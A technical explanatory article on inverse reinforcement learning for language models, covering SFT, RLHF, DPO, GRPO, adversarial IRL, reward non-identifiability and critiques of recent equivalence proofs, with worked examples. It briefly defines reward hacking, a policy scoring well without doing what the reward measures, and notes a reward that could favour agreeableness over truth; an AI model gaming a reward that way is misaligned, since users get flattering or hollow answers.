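# Inverse reinforcement learning applied to language model training

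## Language generation as a decision problem, and what it means to infer a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring, from someone's behaviour, what reward they are acting to obtain. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave an early machine-learning treatment of the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and for two decades researchers mostly applied IRL to tasks such as driving and robot control. Since about 2023 they have also applied it to large language models. They usually infer a reward from a set of good example answers, hoping that it will train a model better than copying the answers would. Other researchers start from a finished model and try to infer what reward would explain its behaviour.

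### Writing as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process. An agent in some state takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward, and this repeats until the episode ends. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy.

Language generation closely fits the form of a decision problem. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, illustrate this with the sentence "The color of the sky is blue". The state is the prompt plus any text the model has added, here "The color of the sky". The action is the next token, a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. If the model picks "is", the state becomes "The color of the sky is", and picking "blue" next completes the sentence. The policy is the model itself, which gives a probability to every possible next token.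 Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer.

The current text and the chosen token fully determine the next state, because adding "is" to a piece of text always produces the same longer text, whereas the same push from a robot can have different effects on a cup. Researchers can therefore try out a language policy using only computing time, without a simulator or physical equipment. But there are too many possible answers to list and compare. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size Meta chose for Llama 3, a prompt has more than 16 billion two-token continuations.

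The decision process also lacks a reward, because appending tokens gives no signal of whether the answer is good. The standard training methods differ mostly in how they deal with this.

### Copying, comparing and checking

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does without a reward. Its data are demonstrations, prompts paired with an answer by a person or a stronger model, and training raises the probability of each next token in them:

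$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{demonstrations}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. This method copies answers one token at a time, and is called maximum likelihood in statistics and behaviour cloning in robotics.

The standard objection to copying a demonstrator is that errors compound. During training the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's text, but in use it continues its own. One odd token can take it into a state that no demonstration covers, where the next mistake is more likely. Sun and van der Schaar reproduce the classic worst-case result that if a copied policy errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on the demonstrator's states, its mistakes over $T$ steps can grow as $T^2\epsilon$, against $T\epsilon$ for a policy that trains on its own states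 with an expert correcting it. For a 1,000-token answer, that is a thousandfold gap between the bounds. Researchers disagree about how much of this gap appears in language models. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, an overview of the mathematics, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) cite recent theory and experiments in which behaviour cloning does not deteriorate with length, provided that training minimises the loss exactly, which cannot be guaranteed for a neural network.

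Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies a learned reward instead. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to write to a professor about a late assignment. One answer suggests an apology with a new deadline, and the other recommends "Just say you were busy". A second neural network, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people choose. The usual link between gap and choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

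$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, each wins half the time. An answer that scores one point higher than the other wins about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins about 88%.

With the reward model in hand, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

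The second term is a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\beta$ sets how much the drift costs. Without the penalty the policy tends towards reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. This problem has an exact solution:

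$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ adds up the numerator over all possible answers, so that the probabilities sum to one. In words, the best policy keeps the reference policy's habits and tilts them towards high-reward answers.

A reward model is useful even without any further training. In best-of-N selection, the language model generates N answers and the user sees only the one with the highest reward. Sun and van der Schaar report that this can compete with full reinforcement learning, though generating each reply takes N times as much compute.

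Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy directly to human choices, without a separate reward model. It rearranges the solution for $\pi^*$ to write the difference in reward between two answers in terms of the policy's probabilities, with $Z(x)$ cancelling out.

For some tasks the reward can come from a verifier, a program that checks answers using an answer key, a set of unit tests or a theorem prover. The usual optimiser here is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis on machine-checked software, calls it "a natural default" for this kind of training. GRPO samples a group of answers to one question, scores them all, subtracts the group's average score from each and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is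 right, the raw scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the adjusted scores are about +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training then makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of the rest less likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older method common in RLHF, trains an extra network to estimate how well a half-written answer will turn out. GRPO saves memory by using the group average instead, but the model learns nothing from a question when the sampled answers all succeed or all fail.

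A verifier checks only the properties its author specified. When DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero purely on rule-based rewards, the model's reasoning improved, but it began mixing languages. Zeng and colleagues describe how the company added supervised fine-tuning and preference-based stages to fix the model's prose.

### Stating the inverse problem

IRL takes the demonstrations that SFT would copy and looks for a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal or nearly so. "Nearly" matters, since people are inconsistent and a prompt has many good answers. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, handled this by assuming a demonstrator who favours high-reward behaviour without always choosing the best. For a whole course of action $\tau$ with total reward $R(\tau)$, in a world where each action has a certain result,

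$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z}$$

Two routes with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. This distribution has the highest entropy of all those that match the demonstrations on the features under study, so it adds no preferences beyond those needed for that match. The researchers used more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from Pittsburgh taxi drivers to infer how drivers implicitly weigh turns and each type of road, then predicted the routes of held-out trips. The predicted and real routes shared 79% of their distance on average, compared with 72% for a model that assumes drivers take the fastest route.

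Text generation meets the condition that each action has a certain result, and the formula already appears in RLHF. With $\beta=1$ and a reference policy that treats all answers alike, the RLHF solution $\pi^*$ is the taxi formula. Zeng and colleagues state IRL for language models as a search for the reward whose $\pi^*$ makes the demonstrations most probable. This is the SFT objective with the added constraint that the policy must be the best response to some reward. Under certain conditions the constraint changes nothing, and SFT is itself a form of IRL. Sun and van der Schaar also count RLHF and DPO as IRL, because both infer a reward from human choices. A preference label only ranks one answer above one other, though, whereas a demonstration, on this reading, means the writer chose that answer over everything else they could have written.

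That last phrase is where the trouble lies, because $Z(x)$ sums over everything else the writer could have written. The adversarial version of IRL replaces the sum with samples. It descends from Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, who borrowed the idea from image generators. The current policy answers the prompts. A discriminator, a separate model, trains to tell those answers from the demonstrations, and its output $D$ is the probability it gives to an answer being a demonstration. (The 2016 paper used the opposite labels; most later code uses these.) The policy then trains by reinforcement learning on a reward computed from $D$, commonly

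$$r = \log D - \log(1-D)$$

and the two steps repeat. An answer at $D=0.9$ earns about 2.2, one at $D=0.5$ earns nothing, and one at $D=0.1$ loses 2.2. So the reward is high for whatever currently looks like a demonstration, and it moves as the policy improves. Early attempts to train text generators in this adversarial way lost to plain maximum likelihood.

Once the policy matches the demonstrator, even a perfect discriminator outputs 0.5 for every answer, so every answer gets the same reward. For this reason, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) objected in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Ho and Ermon's method yields a good copy of the expert but no usable reward. Their version builds the policy's probability into the formula for $D$, so that a separate reward term remains after training.

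### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Whether the surviving term is *the* reward is another matter. Suppose a demonstrator always completes "The color of the sky" with "is blue", and consider two candidate rewards, each paying nothing for any token not listed:

- Reward A pays 0 for "is", then 1 for "blue" and 0 for anything else.
- Reward B pays 1 for "is", then 0 for "blue" and −1 for anything else.

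"Is blue" receives a total reward of 1 under both A and B, and "is green" receives 0. Every complete answer has the same total under A as under B, so the same policy is optimal for both, and no number of demonstrations can distinguish A from B. This is called non-identifiability, and it is harmless until the circumstances change. If answers are cut off after one token, B still rewards "is", while A gives the same reward whatever the model writes.

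Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measured this ambiguity for demonstrators who act noisily but favour higher rewards. Even when the policy is known perfectly, one number per state remains free, and any choice of those numbers gives a reward that explains the behaviour exactly. Without the noise the ambiguity is greater, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal. Scoring whole answers instead of tokens removes much of the freedom, but adding five points to every answer to one prompt still leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged. An inferred reward therefore cannot be used to tell whether a good poem written for one prompt is worth more than a good proof written for another.

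More varied demonstrations can reduce the ambiguity in the reward. Cao and colleagues show that observing the same demonstrator in sufficiently different environments, or with different discount factors, determines the reward up to an additive constant. Text generation offers little room to vary the environment, which always just appends a token.

Limited data add a second, less formal ambiguity. If every demonstration is both true and agreeable to the person asking, a reward for truth and a reward for agreeableness fit the demonstrations equally well. The two rewards favor different answers when the true answer is unwelcome.

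### Why the idea came back, and its two uses

One motive for reviving inverse reinforcement learning despite these problems is that the data already existed. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a Google DeepMind study, start from the observation that imitation accounts for most language model training, and that next-token prediction ignores how each token affects later ones. Zeng and colleagues ask why developers learn rewards from preference data and never from the demonstrations they have already collected. The public datasets differ greatly in size, with UltraChat holding 774,000 demonstration dialogues and UltraFeedback, a well-known preference set, covering 64,000 prompts.

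Preference labels cost money, can be noisy, and raise privacy concerns. Verifiers cost little to run, but they exist only for tasks whose answers can be checked for correctness, which leaves out most of what people ask a chatbot for. Sun and van der Schaar give both points as reasons to learn rewards from demonstrations.

The cost argument is weaker than it sounds. According to the same two surveys, a demonstration usually costs more than a preference label, because writing a good answer is harder than choosing between two. Demonstrations are plentiful in the sense that people have already written many and a stronger model can write more, but a stronger model can also label preferences, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback. The case for IRL therefore depends less on the price of new data than on getting more out of demonstrations a developer already has.

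In 2000, Ng and Russell named two purposes for IRL, both of which apply to language models. One was to acquire skilled behaviour from an expert. For language models, this means inferring a reward from demonstrations, then optimising the policy against it or using it for best-of-N selection. Ambiguity about the reward is tolerable for this purpose, because any reward that leads to good answers will do, at least on prompts like those in the data.

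The other purpose was to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. The modern counterpart is to examine a trained model by treating its answers as demonstrations and inferring the reward behind them. Investigators can collect as many answers as their budget allows, and with open weights they can also get the exact probability of every token, which no human demonstrator can provide. But Cao and colleagues' result holds even when the policy is known perfectly, so a whole family of rewards would still fit all this data.

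## When supervised fine-tuning is already reward inference

If the inferred reward can be any function, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) have the same target policy, and a short formula gives a reward that would explain the fine-tuned model. Since 2024, several research groups have published versions of this equivalence under different assumptions, and some of the published steps are invalid.

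### From a reward to a policy and back

The RLHF objective has the exact solution $\pi^* = \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}/Z$. To see why, solve this for the reward, which gives $r = \beta(\log \pi^* - \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + \log Z)$, and substitute that into the RLHF objective. The $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ terms cancel, and for each prompt

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

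A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only between identical distributions. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, and its score is $\beta \log Z(x)$.

IRL runs the calculation backwards, looking for the reward whose $\pi^*$ gives the demonstrations the highest average log-probability. Write $p(y \mid x)$ for how often demonstrators answer prompt $x$ with $y$. A small increase in the reward for one answer changes that average at the rate

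$$\frac{1}{\beta}\big[\,p(y \mid x) - \pi^*(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

The reward should therefore go up for answers that demonstrators write more often than $\pi^*$ does, and down for answers they write less often. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses the same rule to train a reward network, estimating the two terms from sampled answers. If nothing limits the reward, the adjustments stop only when $\pi^* = p$. SFT also ends at $p$, because $p$ is the policy that makes the demonstrations most likely.

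Ho and Ermon proved this result for Markov decision processes in general in 2016, before it was applied to language models. They showed that if nothing restricts or penalises the reward, reinforcement learning on the inferred reward produces a policy that takes each action in each state as often as the expert does.

Setting $\pi^* = p$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

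where $c(x)$ can be any number that depends only on the prompt. With a trained policy $\pi$ in place of $p$, this is the policy's implicit reward, the one for which $\pi$ would be the RLHF optimum. DPO fits this same formula to preference labels.

Under the right assumptions, SFT and IRL optimise the same quantity. This result is more substantive than the claim that SFT "learns an implicit reward", because the formula for that reward applies to any policy that gives every answer some probability, including a network with random weights.

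### A prompt with three answers

Suppose someone asks a model how to tell a landlord that the heating is broken, and only three replies are possible. One is curt ("Tell him to fix it"), one is a short polite note, and one is a detailed polite note listing the dates of each fault. With $\beta = 1$ and $c(x) = 0$, the numbers might be:

| Reply | Reference policy | Demonstrations | Inferred reward | Fit if the reward depends only on politeness |
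|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.916 | 0.20 |
| Short polite | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Detailed polite | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.916 | 0.32 |

Each reward is the logarithm of the demonstration frequency divided by the reference probability, so the detailed note gets $\log(0.5/0.2) = 0.916$. Multiplying the reference probabilities by $e^r$ recovers the demonstration frequencies of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 exactly.

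The rewards depend heavily on the reference policy. If the reference probabilities had been 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the same demonstrations would imply rewards of 0.69, 0 and −0.18, and the curt reply would score highest even though the demonstrators wrote it least often. Ordinary SFT has no reference policy in its objective, so anyone inferring a reward from an SFT model has to choose one. The base model is the natural choice, but a uniform distribution or a half-trained checkpoint would be equally valid mathematically, and each gives a different reward for the same model.

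If the reward can depend only on whether a reply is polite, it has a single free parameter $w$, the bonus for politeness. The reference policy gives the two polite replies a combined probability of 0.5, and the demonstrators choose one of them 80% of the time, so the best fit must satisfy $e^w/(1+e^w) = 0.8$. That gives $e^w = 4$, or $w \approx 1.39$. The last column of the table shows the resulting policy. It writes polite replies as often as the demonstrators do, but it keeps the reference policy's 3:2 preference for the short note because this reward is the same for both polite replies. SFT with an unrestricted policy would still reach probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

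Zeng and colleagues note that fitting a reward that is a weighted sum of features is the Lagrangian dual of a maximum-entropy problem. When the problem includes a reference policy, the fitted policy is the one closest to the reference among all policies that write polite replies 80% of the time. Measured by KL divergence, it closes about 70% of the gap between the reference policy and the demonstrations.

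The restricted reward fits worse on this prompt, and the argument for using it concerns other prompts. Suppose no demonstration covers requests for help with a complaint to an airline, and the reference policy answers them politely 30% of the time. An unrestricted reward has no data here, so it stays flat and the policy stays at 30%. The restricted reward's politeness bonus still applies and multiplies the odds of a polite reply by four, which raises the share to 63%. That is right if the demonstrators care about politeness in general, rather than only with landlords. Ho and Ermon similarly warn that when the class of rewards leaves out the one that explains the expert, a policy can do at least as well as the expert on every reward in the class and still behave differently.

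### Three routes to the same result

*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024), a set of preliminary notes, treats SFT as reducing the divergence between the demonstrators' distribution over answers, $p$, and the policy's, $\pi$. Maximising the likelihood of whole answers is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$. This averages over the demonstrators' answers, so it heavily penalises a policy for giving almost no probability to something they wrote. A policy that cannot match $p$ exactly will therefore spread its probability to cover all their answers. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$, averages over the policy's own answers and penalises it for writing what the demonstrators would not, so it favours a policy that concentrates on some of their answers. The value of $p$ for an arbitrary answer is unknown, so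 Sun proposes training a discriminator to estimate the reverse divergence.

Sun's account of SFT contains no reward. The paper's title is justified only by Ho and Ermon's result that matching an expert's behaviour and inferring an unrestricted reward are dual forms of one optimisation problem.

Sun also derives the objective for matching the distribution of text-and-next-token pairs instead of whole answers. It is SFT with heavier weights on early tokens, because an early token affects the probability of reaching everything after it. A direct count gives the tokens of a four-token answer weights in the ratio 4:3:2:1. Sun's printed formula, $(K-k)/K$ for token $k$ of an answer whose tokens run from 0 to $K$, gives the last token no weight. This looks like an off-by-one error, and it would matter in practice because the last token ends the answer. With the corrected weights, the optimal unrestricted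 policy is still $p$. The weighting matters only when the policy has to trade errors on some tokens against errors on others.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove a token-by-token version. They build on *IQ-Learn* (2021), an imitation method by Divyansh Garg and colleagues that searches for a soft Q-function instead of a reward. For a text $s$ and a next token $a$, $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for adding $a$ plus the value of the resulting text. The value of a text is $V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, which counts future reward plus a bonus for keeping the writing varied, and the optimal policy gives each token the probability $e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$. For a fixed policy, rewards and soft Q-functions correspond one to one, so searching over Q-functions is equivalent to searching over rewards. It also avoids training a new policy for every candidate reward.

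With no discounting of later tokens and no penalty on the reward, the IQ-Learn objective for a demonstration of $H$ tokens is

$$J(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}[V(s_0)]$$

Each bracket is the reward for one token, so the sum is the demonstration's total reward. $V(s_0)$ is the best score available from the prompt, including the variety bonus, so $J$ measures how far the demonstration falls short of that score. Adding and subtracting $V(s_t)$ inside the sum makes the values cancel in a chain, leaving $\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, the SFT objective.

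For a two-token answer, let $V(s_0)=2$, $Q(s_0,a_0)=1.8$, $V(s_1)=1.5$ and $Q(s_1,a_1)=1.2$, with a value of zero at the end. The token rewards are $1.8-1.5=0.3$ and $1.2-0=1.2$. Their total is 1.5, which is 0.5 less than $V(s_0)$. The token log-probabilities are $1.8-2=-0.2$ and $1.2-1.5=-0.3$, which add up to the same difference, $-0.5$.

Li and colleagues conclude that SFT implicitly learns a dense reward, meaning one for every token. SFT does determine the answer's total reward, up to a constant for the prompt, but not how that total is divided between tokens. Adding 1 to $V(s_1)$ and to every Q-value at $s_1$ changes the two token rewards to −0.7 and 2.2 but leaves all the model's probabilities the same. The amount added is the one free number per state that Cao and colleagues identified. Li and colleagues argue that any choice will do, because such shifts never change which policy is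 optimal. In their reinforcement learning algorithm, a token's reward is its log-probability under the finished SFT model minus its log-probability under a checkpoint from halfway through SFT. They subtract the second term because log-probabilities alone would favour short answers.

Another theorem is meant to justify trusting the inferred reward. It bounds the reward's error by the policy's error divided by $\mu$, the strength of a penalty on large rewards. But the equivalence with SFT requires a reward with no penalty, which makes $\mu$ zero and the bound infinite. Adding a penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the proof also assumes that the trained policy matches the demonstrator exactly, and with a penalised reward it generally matches only approximately. The theorem therefore gives no assurance about rewards read from an ordinary SFT model.

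Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, set out to bring SFT and DPO under one theory. They start from a policy that minimises its distance from the demonstrations plus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the base model. The distance can be any f-divergence, a family of measures that average some convex function $f$ of the ratio between two probabilities. They turn the problem into a search over rewards:

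$$\max_r\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[-f^*(-r)] - \beta \log Z_r(x)$$

This is written for whole answers to a single prompt. Here $f^*$ is the convex conjugate, $f^*(t) = \sup_u\{ut - f(u)\}$. If $f^*(t) = t$, the objective is the demonstrations' average reward minus the best attainable score. This difference reduces to $\beta$ times the SFT log-likelihood plus a constant. Wang and colleagues say that total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, has this conjugate, and conclude that SFT is the total-variation case of their theory.

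The conjugate of total variation equals $t$ only when $t$ is between −½ and ½, and it is infinite above ½. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka warn in *f-GAN* (2016), the source of Wang and colleagues' table of divergences, that a learned function has to stay where the conjugate is finite. Wang and colleagues keep that limit through most of their proof but drop it in the step that produces SFT.

The omission changes the answer. Under total variation, the useful rewards lie within a band of width 1, but the landlord example requires a spread of 1.83 between the curt reply and the detailed one. Solving the total-variation problem properly for that example, with $\beta=1$, gives probabilities of 0.335, 0.300 and 0.365, a little over halfway from the reference policy to the demonstrations. SFT matches the demonstrations, at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

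One function $f$ has a conjugate equal to $t$ everywhere, but it is zero when the two distributions agree and infinite otherwise, so using it as a distance requires an exact match. The corrected version of this theory, like the "linear conjugate" that Li and colleagues assume, therefore leads back to Ho and Ermon's unrestricted reward.

In Wang and colleagues' formula, the reference policy enters SFT only as a constant, so the SFT loss does not keep the model near its starting point. They suggest a lower learning rate as a substitute. They trained Mistral 7B at a rate of $10^{-6}$ instead of the usual $2\times10^{-5}$ and then ran DPO with unchanged settings. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares answers head to head, rose from 15.6% to 21.5%. Llama 3 8B gained about two points from a similar change. The results were mixed, however, and with SimPO, a variant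 of DPO, in place of DPO on Mistral, the score on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, dropped from 22.6% to 14.9%. A lower learning rate can help for many reasons, such as less overfitting, so the gains are only weak evidence for the theory.

### RLHF as imitation of the winning answers

Conversely, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* that RLHF is a way of imitating the answers people chose. They define a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r}$ and fit the reward so that this policy makes the chosen answers as likely as possible, which is IRL with those answers as demonstrations. The loss contains $\log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. For each pair, they replace the reference policy with one that gives half its probability to the chosen answer and half to the rejected one. The sum then has two terms,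 and the loss becomes, up to a constant, the standard Bradley-Terry loss for training reward models. The reinforcement learning stage then moves the language model towards the fitted policy by minimising a reverse KL divergence. For $\beta = 1$, they conclude that the final model, the fitted policy and the distribution of chosen answers coincide at the optimum.

Replacing the reference policy with a different two-answer distribution for each pair is a large change. Zeng and colleagues do a similar calculation but conclude more narrowly that reward modelling in RLHF is equivalent to IRL when only two answers are possible.

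The claim already fails with three answers. Suppose their true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and the reference policy produces each equally often. Suppose also that people compare every pair equally often and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The best answer makes up 54% of the winners, the middle one 33% and the worst 13%. RLHF with $\beta = 1$ gives them shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. At $\beta = 0.5$, the best answer's share rises to 87%.

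RLHF goes further than imitation would, because the reward model uses the information about which answer lost. In SFT on the chosen answers, a win over a weak answer and a win over a strong one each add the same training example. Xiao and colleagues ask why this kind of SFT does worse than RLHF. They say that both would reach the same policy given full data coverage and unlimited computation, and that the gap arises because forward and reverse KL behave differently when data coverage and computation are limited. In the three-answer case, the gap remains even with unlimited data and computation, because the two methods have different targets.

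### Where the equivalence breaks

Real reward models are neural networks, far more flexible than a single politeness bonus, but design choices can still limit them. The basic version of Cai and colleagues' method uses a classifier's probability that an answer came from the expert as the reward, which therefore lies between 0 and 1. In the landlord example, the highest and lowest rewards must differ by $1.83\beta$, so a reward of this kind can reproduce the demonstrations only if $\beta$ is below about 0.55.

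The policy is a neural network too, so ordinary SFT is also restricted. Training on one prompt changes its answers to others through shared weights, just as a reward network's scores carry over from prompt to prompt. The practical difference is that SFT generalises through the policy's weights, while IRL generalises through the reward model's weights and then trains the policy on that reward, possibly on prompts with no demonstrations. Theory doesn't settle which works better.

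Demonstration datasets typically hold one answer per prompt. An unrestricted fit to such data memorises it, giving that answer a probability of 1 and every other answer a reward of minus infinity. Ho and Ermon made the same objection to their own theorem, since with a finite sample, a policy that matches the expert exactly can never visit a state that the expert happened not to visit. They therefore penalised the reward, while SFT avoids the problem through shared weights and early stopping. The exact equivalence between SFT and IRL thus holds in a regime that practitioners try to avoid, and how the two methods behave outside it depends on what keeps each from memorising.

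Li and colleagues state their result for undiscounted rewards. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the values still cancel if token $t$ of the demonstration is also weighted by $\gamma^t$. The objective becomes $\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, which is SFT with less weight on later tokens. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the hundredth token counts for 0.6% as much as the first. An unrestricted policy would still end at $p$, but a real model would fit the openings of answers at the expense of the rest.

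If training discounts the values but weights all tokens equally, the values don't fully cancel, leaving $(1-\gamma)$ times their sum over intermediate states. An optimiser could then raise the objective without limit by increasing the values without changing the policy, so the method needs some way to limit the values and is no longer SFT. Wulfmeier and colleagues, who brought IQ-Learn's approach to language models, use a temporal-difference form that links the values of successive states.

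IRL with a separate reward model normally alternates between updating the reward and training the policy on it. The likelihood gradient requires answers from a policy fully optimised for the current reward, but in practice they come from a policy that is only partly optimised for it.

The loss often changes as well. Zeng and colleagues point out that the exact objective has no upper limit when optimised directly, and they suggest applying a log-sigmoid to the reward gap between a demonstration and a generated answer. This is sensible, but it changes the policy that training settles on. For an unrestricted reward, the best log-sigmoid fit is $\log(p/\pi)$ plus a constant, where $\pi$ is the current policy. With a fixed reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the two steps balance only where $\pi$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,p}$. For the landlord prompt, that gives 0.34, 0.32 and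 0.34, partway between the reference policy and the demonstrations. A smaller $\beta$ moves the balance closer to the demonstrations.

**Hidden reasoning traces.** Many current models write a reasoning trace, text in which they work towards an answer, before the answer itself. A set of questions and expert answers contains no such traces. As Cai and colleagues explain, the probability of an answer is then a sum over every trace that could have come before it:

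$$\pi(a \mid q) = \sum_z \pi(a, z \mid q)$$

where $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer and $z$ the trace. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens there are about $10^{510}$ possible traces of 100 tokens. Nobody can compute that sum, so SFT cannot maximise the likelihood of the expert answers for a model that reasons first. It can train the model to answer at once, or it can train on traces that another model has made up, but those are different objectives.

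In principle, IRL still works when the demonstrations contain answers but no reasoning. Cai and colleagues prove that if the reward depends only on the question and the answer, the best policy's overall probability for each answer has the familiar form, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)\,e^{r/\beta}$ divided by a constant. Updating the reward requires only expert answers and sampled answers, so there is no need to sum over reasoning traces. The policy's reasoning changes as a side effect. Suppose the reference policy uses two lines of reasoning equally often, one reaching an expert-quality answer 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the reward is 2 for such an answer and 0 otherwise. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy uses the better line 80% of the time.

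## Reading a reward from the model's own token probabilities

Several methods compute a reward from the probabilities a language model gives to every possible next token, without training a discriminator. All of them face the problem that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) leaves one number undetermined at every point in the text, so the probabilities alone are not enough to calculate each token's reward. Wulfmeier and colleagues train the model to supply the missing numbers, while Li and colleagues use a training algorithm for which these numbers should not matter.

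### A likelihood loss with a penalty on the reward

Wulfmeier and colleagues start from *IQ-Learn*, the 2021 method that searches for a soft Q-function instead of a reward. They look for a policy whose choices of next token, and the texts in which it makes them, match the demonstrators', and they add a bonus for varied output with weight $\lambda$. If the chi-squared divergence measures the mismatch, the problem reduces to a loss over the demonstrations alone:

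$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\Big[-\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\big(v(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma\, v(s')\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is the demonstration's next token, $s'$ is the text with that token added, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The model's logits, the raw scores it converts into token probabilities, serve as the Q-values, and the value $v(s)$ comes from them.

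The first term is the ordinary SFT loss, and the whole loss reduces to it when $\lambda = 0$. Since $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - v(s)$, the bracket in the second term equals $Q(s,a) - \gamma v(s')$, which is the implied reward for the token. The second term therefore penalises large token rewards. It is also the temporal-difference term, because it relates $v(s)$ to $v(s')$.

The penalty's effect is easiest to see when several demonstrations share a prompt. If the three replies to the tenant with broken heating are single tokens that demonstrators choose 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, the best $v$ is minus the average log-probability of the demonstrations. The second term then becomes $\lambda$ times the variance of those log-probabilities, which penalizes rating one demonstrated reply far above another. SFT gives the replies probabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, while the full loss gives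 0.22, 0.31 and 0.47 at $\lambda = 0.1$, and 0.28, 0.33 and 0.39 at $\lambda = 1$. The penalty evens out the probabilities of the demonstrated replies without moving any probability to other replies.

The penalty constrains the model much less when each prompt has only one demonstration, as in most datasets. With $\gamma = 1$, the model can bring every reward on the demonstration to zero by making $v(s)$ equal to minus the log-probability of the rest of the demonstration. For a two-token answer with log-probabilities of −0.2 and −0.3, that means $v = 0.5$ at the prompt and $v = 0.3$ after the first token. In effect, the model has to forecast how improbable the remaining text will be. These forecasts share weights with the token predictions, so the extra task may well improve the predictions, but the loss doesn't guarantee it. A model that has memorised every demonstration also reaches a loss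 of zero, with all its values at zero.

Once training ends, the reward for any token is $r = Q(s,a) - \gamma v(s')$. Applying this formula to an ordinary SFT model does not give a meaningful reward, because SFT does not fix the offset of the logits at each point in the text. Wang and colleagues still read Q-values from SFT logits, assuming that the unknown offsets vary less from one text to another than the values do.

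### What the 2024 experiments found

Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of T5 and the Gecko version of PaLM 2, Google models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, small even for 2024. The tasks were GSM8K (school maths problems), XSUM (one-sentence summaries of news articles), TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) and WMT22 (English-to-German translation, with 285 million examples). They measured quality with each benchmark's usual metric and diversity with Self-BLEU, which is higher when a model's answers share more wording and are therefore less diverse.

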